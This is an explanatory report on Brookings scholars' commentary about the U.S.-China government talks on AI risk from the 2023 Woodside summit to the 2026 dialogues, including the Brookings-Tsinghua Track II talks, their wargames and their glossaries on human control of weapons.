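# Brookings commentary on the 2023–2024 U.S.-China government talks on AI risk

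## What did Biden and Xi agree at Woodside, and how did Brookings first respond?

The United States and China, which both wanted to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), held government talks to discuss its dangers. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to the talks on 15 November 2023, when they met at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, during a week of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit meetings. Officials met only once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) that the Americans complained there about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation*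 (2024), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, commented on this diplomacy, and some were also involved in parallel unofficial talks. Sisson notes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that Brookings has held these talks, on AI and national security, with Tsinghua University in Beijing since October 2019.

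At Woodside, Biden and Xi agreed to set up the two countries' first official channel on AI. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Unofficial talks are called Track II, which Ryan Hass of Brookings defines in a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026), as dialogues between "former officials and experts that don't have a government affiliation". Officials in Track I meetings speak for their governments and can commit them, within limits, while Track II participants can float ideas that either government may later pick up or disown. R. David Edelman, a former U.S. official who takes part in the talks with Tsinghua, concedes in the same episode that Track II can never claim more access than Track I.

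### One agreement, two readouts

Biden listed three results when he met reporters that evening, starting with cooperation against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, then the return of direct contact between the two militaries, and finally AI. He said the governments would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). He gave no date, agenda or delegation, and none of the reporters he called on asked about it.

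Each government also published a readout, its own summary of the meeting. Washington and Beijing once negotiated joint texts word by word, but Hass recalls in Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that they moved to separate but coordinated fact sheets around the end of Barack Obama's first term. The two Woodside readouts have nearly identical English passages on passenger flights and climate change, so officials evidently agreed on that wording in advance.

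The American and Chinese accounts of the meeting both use the phrase "government talks" in relation to AI, but only the American account gives a purpose for the talks. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirm that government talks should address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), they agree to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various areas, including "China-U.S. government talks on AI". Xinhua's two-sentence news item *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) also reports the agreement without giving a reason for it.

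Hass and Graham Webster, a China technology scholar at Stanford University, noted this difference in January 2024 in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They called the Chinese account "more circumspect" and took the gap as a sign that the two countries did not agree on what problem the talks were meant to solve. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington institute, had made a similar point the day after the summit. In Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023), he called the AI agreement a "modest deliverable" and the Chinese statement the vaguer of the two.

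Two weeks before the summit, China had joined the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, so the omission doesn't imply that China was indifferent to AI risk. The Chinese readout also mentions AI four times, always as a field for cooperation, and Xi lists it with climate change among the new areas of common interest.

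A likelier explanation is China's objection to U.S. export controls, the rules that limit its access to advanced chips and related technology. A few paragraphs further down in the same document, Xi protests against the controls and calls them a way of containing China. In the American readout, Biden promises to keep preventing the use of advanced U.S. technology against U.S. security. A government that wants the controls lifted has some reason to prefer a broad heading like "cooperation", under which it can bring them up, to a narrow one like "safety". This is an inference, because the connection appears in neither readout.

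The AI agreement was also less specific than those on military communication and narcotics. Both readouts name the military forums that would resume: the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, and telephone calls between theater commanders. They also announce a working group on narcotics. They don't specify a body, level of seniority or schedule for AI.

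Neither text mentions nuclear weapons in its AI passage, although press reports had raised hopes that they would. On the Saturday before the summit, the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) collected reactions from specialists, who doubted that either country would accept a binding ban but thought that human control of nuclear weapons was the easiest point to agree on. But the State Department had recently removed a passage on such control from its own voluntary declaration on military AI, fearing it would keep other governments from endorsing the rest.

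The published Woodside agreement provides only for government talks, whose subject in the American version is AI risk and safety. Some later accounts blur this point. In *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties*, Gupta (2024) writes that the new AI group aims to keep unsupervised AI out of the command of critical weapons, especially nuclear ones. Officials may well have had that aim in mind, and Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House was interested in it.

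### The scholars

Of the Brookings scholars who wrote or spoke about the talks, Hass has the longest record in U.S. diplomacy with China. He directs the institution's John L. Thornton China Center and was previously a Foreign Service officer in Beijing, Seoul and Ulaanbaatar. He then worked in the White House, where, according to Ke in *Navigating High-Level Exchanges*, he advised President Obama on China, Taiwan and Mongolia. Edelman says he in effect ran Xi's last state visit to the United States, in 2015. Hass has also taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue for seven years, so when he writes about the value of talking to Chinese experts, he is partly describing his own work.

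Colin Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's senior civilian post for strategy and planning, from 2021 until July 2023, four months before the Woodside summit. He had earlier been Biden's national security adviser when Biden was vice president. He now has a post at Stanford as well as his Brookings affiliation. Webster, who wrote the "roadmap" with Hass, has no comparable record in government. He is also at Stanford, where he edits DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

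Patricia Kim, who works on Chinese foreign policy and U.S.-China relations, was a fellow at Brookings at the time of the summit and is now a senior fellow. Her Brookings profile, *Patricia M. Kim*, lists research posts and no government office, though she directed a project on U.S.-China strategic stability at the U.S. Institute of Peace, which Congress founded. She also held a nuclear security fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations.

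Brookings took no collective position on the AI talks. Each of its publications carries a notice that it "represents the sole views of its author(s)". In this report, "Brookings commentary" means the arguments of a handful of individuals, who did not all address the same questions.

### Kim's assessment

Kim was the first of them to respond. On 16 November 2023, the day after the summit, she discussed it for about ten minutes on Brookings' daily-affairs podcast, in the episode *Will positive momentum from the Biden-Xi meeting last?* (2023).

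Kim found that the summit's results largely matched expectations, which were low. The two governments had promised little and warned against expecting a breakthrough. Hass had similarly observed in Brookings' *Is progress possible when Biden and Xi meet?* that neither government had false hopes of dramatic improvement. In Kim's account, the purpose was to steady a relationship that had gone badly wrong. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China cut off eight areas of cooperation, including three dialogues between the militaries. Early in 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon over the United States set off another crisis.

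She singled out two gains, military communication channels and an agreement on the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl. American and Chinese forces operate close to each other every day in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and she argued that without working channels, commanders would struggle to correct a misperception before it grew into a conflict. She called the fentanyl agreement a big win for the United States because Biden could show American voters a concrete result from meeting Xi. She thought Beijing had probably done less than it could in the past because it regarded opioids as an American problem and had little incentive to help a hostile Washington.

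Kim also explained why China wanted stable relations with the United States. Business confidence was low, foreign direct investment had turned negative, and youth unemployment had reached a record. Xi had recently lost both a foreign minister and a defence minister. Elections in Taiwan and the United States lay ahead, and both tend to strain relations. Stability also mattered a good deal to Beijing because China's standing with Washington often affects its dealings with American allies, many of which are large economies.

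But she pointed out that none of the agreements were "technically binding." It was hard to know, she said, how faithfully either government would carry them out or whether they would survive the next crisis, which she considered inevitable. If the channels broke down again, she expected reopening them to be harder than before. She said the Biden administration would have to show in an election season that the new working groups produced results and that cooperation did not mean compromising on national security or American values. She urged both governments to "depoliticize diplomacy and functional channels of communication" and keep them running whatever the state of the relationship.

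Both gains Kim had named materialized in the following weeks. Gupta reports that by January 2024 China had acted against suppliers of synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals and had resumed reporting incidents to an international narcotics database after a gap of nearly three years. The two countries' most senior military officers spoke by video on 21 December. But the fentanyl agreement also involved a U.S. concession that Kim did not mention. On the day her podcast appeared, the Commerce Department removed a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security from its trade blacklist. The institute had been listed since 2020 for its part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities, and the grounds for listing it had not changed. Its removal is hard to reconcile with Kim's hope that the administration could show cooperation without any concession on values.

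Many others shared Kim's doubt about the next crisis. Cottle, Roberts and Tran open with the same question in *Experts react*, an Atlantic Council collection. Isaac Kardon, writing with Sheehan for Carnegie, pointed to a reason for it, Beijing's long habit of suspending military contacts to show displeasure and then offering to restore them as a concession. If Kardon is right, depoliticizing such channels would require China to give up a tool it finds useful, and Kim did not say what would persuade it to do so. Kardon was also less impressed than Kim by the restored military links, which he thought would remove only a small part of the risk.

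Neither Kim nor her host mentions AI in the podcast, so her view of the AI talks can only be inferred from what she says about the summit's agreements in general. The omission is less odd than it may seem now, since the Atlantic Council's experts also counted the military hotline and fentanyl as more or less the only specific outcomes. Still, her general doubts fit the AI talks better than they fit the two agreements she praised. The military channels had years of practice behind them, and on fentanyl each government had something definite to deliver. The AI talks had no such history or commitments, so the governments would lose little by abandoning them.

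Kim appears to have published nothing since on the AI talks, the Geneva meeting or the Lima statement. Her closest comments came in a May 2026 Brookings podcast about President Trump's visit to Beijing. After that visit, the two governments confirmed plans for a new official dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Kim called the summit "thin on substance" and wanted to see what working-level processes would follow, much as she had in 2023. The question about AI went to her colleague Kyle Chan, a technology specialist.

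Brookings mentioned AI soon after Woodside, in its China Center's newsletter of 30 November. The summary line began with "U.S.-China cooperation on AI" (Brookings, 2023), referring to a CNBC interview with Cheng Li, a former director of the center. The institution's first detailed treatment of the new channel seems to have been the "roadmap" that Webster and Hass published in January, two months after the summit and four months before officials met.

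## What did Brookings scholars want from the official talks, and how did Geneva measure up?

The Woodside agreement gave officials a channel but no agenda, and Webster and Hass proposed one in their January 2024 roadmap for Brookings. They thought the word "AI" was an obstacle, because in U.S.-China discussions it could refer to self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, facial recognition, face-swapping apps or a robot apocalypse. Two delegations could agree to discuss AI and then find they had prepared for different topics. Webster and Hass accepted "AI" as an umbrella term, provided officials chose specific problems to discuss and set aside those they could not hope to solve.

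The Brookings scholars put military uses of AI first, though they called this arguably the hardest topic. Both armed forces already relied on forms of AI in autopilots, targeting and intelligence analysis, so the scholars saw no point in asking either to renounce it. They wanted the governments to work towards common expectations of how rigorously a military should test an AI-enabled system before fielding it. As an early success, they suggested an understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons.

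Webster and Hass next discussed data, which advanced models need in large amounts. American and Chinese researchers could in principle share data to study disease or climate risks. But China's Data Security Law treats foreign access to data as a danger, U.S. legislators had similar worries about China, and human genome and remote sensing data are especially sensitive. Webster and Hass pointed to privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a developer train a model on personal information without seeing it. They proposed that experts from both countries write standards that both governments would trust, beginning with a few sectors. They also wanted the two countries to use compatible systems for labelling or watermarking AI output, since a scheme that only one country adopted would have limited effect.

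They were just as definite about what the talks should leave out. China might want to contest export controls, but this would be "a nonstarter" because the Biden administration would not move on them. If the Americans used the talks to condemn China's domestic surveillance, "however justified", the talks would end up in a "cul-de-sac". Unless the governments agreed on common objectives, they risked creating "another forum for ritual airing of grievances".

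This advice asked more of Beijing than of Washington. Export controls were China's main complaint about American AI policy, and the United States could change them. The United States objected to surveillance as part of how China governs itself, but no U.S. official can have expected a meeting on AI to change that. Webster and Hass did not explain why China would drop the subject it cared about most, beyond the general benefit of successful talks.

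Hass revisited the agenda with Kahl in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published in April 2024, a few weeks before officials met. Military AI still came first, now with an emphasis on human oversight to avoid unintended escalation. Hass and Kahl replaced data sharing with shared dangers, which a government can want protection from without trusting its rival. These included AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, electrical grids and air traffic control, and the use of AI to develop and release pathogens.

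Hass and Kahl also added deepfakes to the list, mostly as questions. They asked how a government could find out who made a fake video that interferes in an election, and why; what limits should apply to states that use AI in information operations; and whom Washington or Beijing should contact when such a video comes from the other country. They wanted guidelines early, drawing on the lessons of cybersecurity. The questions were sensible, but they were the part of the list most likely to cause trouble, because talks about videos that undermine public confidence in leaders soon become talks about censorship and propaganda. Those subjects are close to the domestic matters that Hass, in January, had wanted to keep out.

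### The Geneva meeting

Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation in May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, also took part. Before the talks, American officials told reporters that U.S. technology controls were not up for negotiation.

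The two governments issued no joint statement. The White House said the delegations exchanged views on how each country approaches AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans raised concerns about "the misuse of AI", including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said they discussed AI's risks, its global governance and other matters of concern to either government. It wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance, and it protested against American "restrictions and pressure".

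Each government had brought a grievance, as Webster and Hass had feared. Their warning about export controls was accurate, since the Chinese raised the subject even though the Americans had already ruled it out. It is harder to say whether the Americans made the other mistake Webster and Hass had warned about. The White House did not specify what it meant by misuse, which could cover domestic surveillance, cyber operations, disinformation or military uses. The two readouts also do not show how much of the day the complaints took up, and a government may feature a protest prominently in its public account because it wants people at home to see it.

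Both governments described the meeting favourably at the time. The White House called it "candid and constructive", and the Chinese foreign ministry called it in-depth, professional and constructive. These are stock diplomatic phrases, and "candid" usually means that the participants disagreed.

Hass was much harsher in July 2026. On a Brookings podcast he recorded in Geneva with Edelman, he called the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two delegations had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. He gave no details, and he had left government years earlier, so he was presumably relying on what others had told him. But his explanation fits the public record. The Americans came to discuss risk and had excluded technology controls, while the Chinese came with a broader list that included them. Diplomats had enough time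 to discover this difference in the six months between Woodside and the Geneva meeting.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, a technology policy consultant, gave a different explanation in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), also published by Brookings that month. They blamed a "mismatch" between the delegations. The United States had sent technical experts and China had sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

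The contrast between a technical American team and a diplomatic Chinese one is probably overstated. Chhabra and Center, whom MacCarthy and Schonander name as heads of the technical team, both held policy posts, and China's delegation included people who weren't diplomats. The choice of delegates may also have reflected what each government wanted from the meeting. If Beijing mainly wanted to protest against export controls, it had good reason to send diplomats, and engineers with the same instructions would have delivered the same protest. Hass's account, that the governments had never agreed on what the meeting was for, better explains why they chose such different people.

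MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting "focused on AI military applications", but the published accounts don't support this. Neither readout mentions weapons, armed forces or nuclear command and control. Before the meeting, an American official complained to reporters that China was deploying AI in civilian life, its military and its security services in ways that harmed the United States and its allies. The Americans may well have repeated this in the room, and readouts omit a great deal, but that would make military AI one of the subjects rather than the focus. Hass and Kahl had wanted it at the top of the agenda, and there is no public evidence that the officials put it there.

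The best case for Geneva is that it set a precedent, though a weak one. The two governments held their first official talks on AI without a breakdown, and Edelman sees "real nonpartisan continuity" in Trump and Xi's later return to the subject. But the Biden administration did not hold a second meeting in its remaining eight months. Officials did not meet again until 2026, under a different arrangement and with different people in charge.

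### Advice for a second attempt

Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave access to a group of organizations so they could strengthen their systems, but included no Chinese institutions and turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from "nonstate actors".

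Hass concluded from 2024 that diplomats should agree on the agenda and expectations before meeting. He thought AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure were the most pressing topics. Edelman added biological terrorism, though he doubted that Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive. Hass also cautioned against judging the talks by any single session, because in seven years of Track II meetings he had seen some that appeared to achieve nothing, followed by sudden advances.

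MacCarthy and Schonander wanted more specific talks, in which experts from the relevant agencies would meet often to compare how they test for and reduce three dangers from AI models: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. Like Webster and Hass, they would exclude export controls. They would also exclude Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to give up open-source models, which users can download and modify. China has built its AI industry on such models and would see this pressure as an attempt to hold it back in the name of safety.

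Above all, MacCarthy and Schonander preferred what Sheehan calls "parallel" action to negotiation. Each country would adopt a safety measure because it thought the measure sensible, without waiting for the other to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander considered two other proposals premature because the two governments first needed a minimum of trust. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, had proposed agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wanted a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft.

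James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also urged caution, telling a Brookings audience in October 2026 that arms control was the wrong framework for now. He argued that the two countries perceive the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need. According to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

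An exchange of views is easy to abandon. The White House described the Geneva meeting as an exchange of views on safety and risk management, with nothing to negotiate, and it led to no second session. MacCarthy and Schonander's answer is regular meetings between specialists, who would build working relationships that could survive a setback. That seems right but incomplete, because the meetings depend on leaders continuing to send the specialists, and a purely voluntary exchange does not oblige them to.

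### Have officials met since?

Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). They considered a channel for raising concerns about AI, the news agency AFP reported in eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News.

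This arrangement was odd given the advice from Brookings. Webster and Hass, and later MacCarthy and Schonander, had wanted to keep AI risk separate from the dispute over chips. The governments instead had their chief economic negotiators handle it as part of a trade negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior Communist Party leaders, and worried that this would make the first meeting political. Like Cai, He Lifeng had political authority. MacCarthy and Schonander had also asked for technical experts, but it is not public whether either delegation included them.

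During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They planned the next round for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

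In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had considered a crisis mechanism too ambitious, though they conceded that the two governments might promise to contact each other about urgent developments. The channel goes some way towards such a mechanism, but it has none of the red lines that Triolo wanted.

Kyle Chan of Brookings was not troubled by the lack of detail. At the October event he recommended "selective sharing", in which the governments would first share limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. He thought it would be a mistake to try to negotiate exact disclosure requirements at the outset. He also considered even a modest official channel very important, because Chinese participants need approval from the top before they can engage. Sheehan named two results that would make the November round worthwhile: a structured, continuing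 dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible.

A Chinese state media commentary on what the November round should discuss, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, sets out a more demanding plan. It proposes that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model, then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it doesn't. The first proposal is close to Webster and Hass's complaint that "AI" is too vague to discuss. The second is the kind of detailed requirement that Chan wanted to postpone. Chan has the better argument for a first step, since a government is unlikely to promise a rival it distrusts that it will promptly disclose its own failures. But the commentary identifies the weakness in his approach: without reporting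 rules, a government may stay silent about an embarrassing incident. None of the commentary's proposals concerns military AI, the topic that Brookings scholars had put first in 2024.

It isn't clear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described a dialogue in Shenzhen that would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Five days later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the next steps for the dialogue, still described the round as planned for November.

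The leaders themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Chinese account from Xinhua. In that account, Xi called for closer communication on security risks and for AI to always remain under human control, but there is no mention of the agreement Bessent described. As at Woodside, the American account is more specific.

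Three days before that meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The leaders still talked about AI risk, which supports MacCarthy and Schonander's view that the United States can tighten export controls and discuss safety at the same time. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

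## How did the unofficial talks with Tsinghua work, and how were they meant to help the governments?

The experts convened by Brookings and Tsinghua met nine times before the Geneva meeting and again a month after it. They said fairly little in public about how they worked until January 2025, when several of them described the dialogue at an online Brookings event, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

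Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, dated the idea to about 2018. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had convinced many people that AI was advancing faster than expected, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. Meserole and his colleagues feared that each government would build up its AI in response to the other, and that the two might stumble into a war neither wanted while barely speaking about the technology. They wanted a channel through which each could explain its intentions and its understanding of AI. They started with only two countries because, in his reading of history, the useful norms on nuclear weapons had first formed bilaterally and then spread.

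Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, recalled that Brookings approached Fu Ying, the center's chair and a former vice foreign minister, after a conference session on AI in July 2019. Fu and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, launched the project. The first round took place in Beijing in October 2019 and the second in Munich in February 2020, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*. The pandemic then forced the teams online. Hass and Kahl, in an April 2024 Brookings article, described the venues as "neutral countries", but "third countries" would be more accurate, since Germany, the most frequent host, is an American ally. The teams had held 11 rounds by January 2025. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues,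 2026) gives the latest count, 14 rounds by June 2026.

Two organizations funded the talks: the Berggruen Institute, a research institute in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest. Forrest opened the January 2025 event and spoke of his fear of an unrestrained arms race. He wants armed forces to adopt the rule "no harm to citizens". Kahl, who has led the American team in recent years, reminded the audience when introducing Forrest that Brookings is independent.

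Some participants were closer to government than Hass's definition of Track II suggests. Zhu Qichao, the Chinese project lead in 2021, worked at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) ends its list of Tsinghua's team with a few "important team members who prefer not to be identified". On the American side, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University helped run a session in Bali in June 2024, and Anthropic's head of geopolitics spoke at two other sessions.

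According to Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024), the two institutions also kept their governments informed by inviting official observers and sending summary reports to government departments. This gave the experts some hope of being heard, but it probably also made some of them, especially those employed by a state, more careful about departing from the official line.

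### Memos, games and glossaries

The teams agreed at the start to keep the talks private, so that nobody would have to defend a tentative idea at home. They first made results public about fourteen months later, when they presented preliminary findings at a Tsinghua forum in December 2020, though Meserole remembered the wait as a few years. Zheng's *South China Morning Post* report on the forum, *China-US relations*, lists the subjects discussed by then as off-limits targets and data for AI weapons, international law, and human oversight. Meserole also considered the dinners and conversations between sessions very important, and thought it lucky that the teams had got to know each other in person before they had to meet by video.

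Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos on how each understood a given topic. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about the ways AI systems fail. If American planners believe that the Chinese military doesn't know how unreliable these systems are and will rush them into service, they have a reason to skip their own safety tests to keep up. Chinese planners with the same belief about the Americans have the same reason. A memo that shows a good understanding of the failures weakens that reason, but it can't show that the writers' government will act on the knowledge. A general under pressure to field a weapon may do so despite knowing the risks.

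Few real accidents with military AI were available to study, so the teams used invented ones. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, started with short hypotheticals, written so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. This let participants discuss an error without accusing anyone or admitting anything. The fifth round, held online in October 2021, used five such cases of escalation. Other scenarios covered autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

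Later, when the experts met in person, Schneider moved on to full games and put Americans and Chinese on the same teams. Each team had to stop an AI-enabled mistake from widening a conventional war. The two delegations took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found their choices informative because each delegation tended to write about what it feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who played in the games, said that AI gave commanders better information faster but also added uncertainties that could lead to escalation. He recalled that almost everyone wanted to keep a human in the loop.

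A separate Track II series, which met in Thailand at about the time of the Geneva meeting, ran a similar exercise. A former senior U.S. official described the scenario to DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024): an algorithm error caused one fictional country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. The participants soon realized that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the military responsible could show that it had already done extensive work on safety and transparency. Schneider's scenarios assumed that neither country wanted the accident, which a government in a real crisis would not know. Her games could teach the players how a crisis might start, but preventing one would also require evidence that only the armed forces can supply.

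The glossaries took the longest. A joint glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2022 by the five nuclear powers recognized under the Non-Proliferation Treaty after ten years of work, had encouraged Xiao. By February 2023, Tsinghua's experts had proposed 64 terms and the Brookings team 42. Tsinghua reports that 25 reached "joint interpretation", and Xiao and Zhu describe a consensus on them. Hass and Kahl, however, said the teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than looking for a shared definition that both could tolerate.

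The published texts support Hass and Kahl's account. Each team wrote its own glossary, with mostly the same headings but different definitions. The American one, published by Brookings (2024) in August 2024 and extended twice since, includes a note that none of its definitions is official. In *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, Xu (2025) quotes Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, as saying the aim was to understand "why we define things differently".

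### What does "meaningful human control" mean?

Diplomats often use this phrase when they discuss autonomous weapons. The American experts took their definition from a primer by two U.S. scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It has three parts:

- Operators make "informed, conscious decisions" about using weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful.
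- The designers have built and tested the weapon, and the operators have trained on it, so that people can control it effectively.

In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts note that the phrase is "not an official military term". They take it to mean that humans confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, instead of leaving the judgement entirely to sensors or software.

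The American definition is mainly about what the human knows, while the Chinese one is mainly about when the human steps in. For example, an officer might approve every strike but have only two seconds for each and see only a dot on a screen. That officer has confirmed each strike, as the Chinese definition requires, but hasn't made an informed decision in the American sense. In another case, a well-trained officer who knows the area and the law might launch a thoroughly tested weapon that then picks out enemy radars by itself. That could satisfy the American definition, which doesn't require a second approval after launch, but it would fail the Chinese one because nobody confirms the target before the strike.

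The Pentagon doesn't officially use the phrase "meaningful human control" either. Its directive on autonomous weapons, which the American glossary quotes elsewhere, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The two presidents could therefore endorse the phrase without committing either military to anything in its own rules.

The term "autonomous weapon" causes similar trouble. The Pentagon defines it as any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can still override it. China's diplomats call such a weapon unacceptable only if it has all of several features, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it kills regardless of the target. A drone that picks its own targets but has a working stop button would be autonomous under the American definition but outside the class China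 has proposed to ban. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who takes part in the other Track II series, told DefenseScoop that Americans and Chinese had talked past each other on this subject until both put their definitions in print.

The teams have since turned to "loss of control", a term more relevant to the official talks of 2026. The American experts apply it to AI systems that humans can no longer direct or oversee. The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, also includes extremists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Only the Chinese definition therefore covers a chatbot that obediently helps a terrorist. If officials set up a channel for reporting "loss of control" without first agreeing on what the term means, they will disagree about what to report.

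The teams differed about the technology itself on one subject, artificial general intelligence, which is AI that equals or surpasses human thinking. Hass had noticed that the Chinese experts were more sceptical about it. Dong attributed this partly to philosophy and partly to Chinese start-ups' need to earn money sooner. Xiao said that experts within China also disagreed fiercely. Schneider thought the label mattered less than what leaders believed, because a leader convinced that a machine had reached that level might let it make decisions about war.

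The comparison works less well where one government has published little. Schneider told the Brookings audience that the United States had already issued and publicly discussed policies on military AI, while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for comparable documents from China. The sources cited in the glossaries support her point. The American glossary relies heavily on Pentagon directives and manuals. The Chinese one cites a 2011 dictionary of military terms and a diplomatic paper submitted to the United Nations, but it also relies on encyclopedias, civilian technical standards and, for "intelligent weapons", the views of Chinese scholars. American readers can therefore learn more from it about how well-connected Chinese experts think than about what the Chinese military requires of its officers.

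### What could the governments take from it?

By April 2024, Hass and Kahl had reported several shared understandings. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the principles of distinction (attacks must target fighters, not civilians) and proportionality (civilian harm must not be excessive for the military gain). Such weapons should also operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

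The first two points were close to what both governments already accepted. China's 2022 paper to the United Nations had said that acceptable autonomous weapons should respect distinction and proportionality and stay under human control, and the Pentagon had its own rule on human judgement. The wording "oversight or control" also leaves open which of two quite different standards applies. The list omits the more ambitious subject of 2020, targets that AI weapons should never attack. The experts' agreement was still useful because each government could then raise these points officially with less fear of a rebuff.

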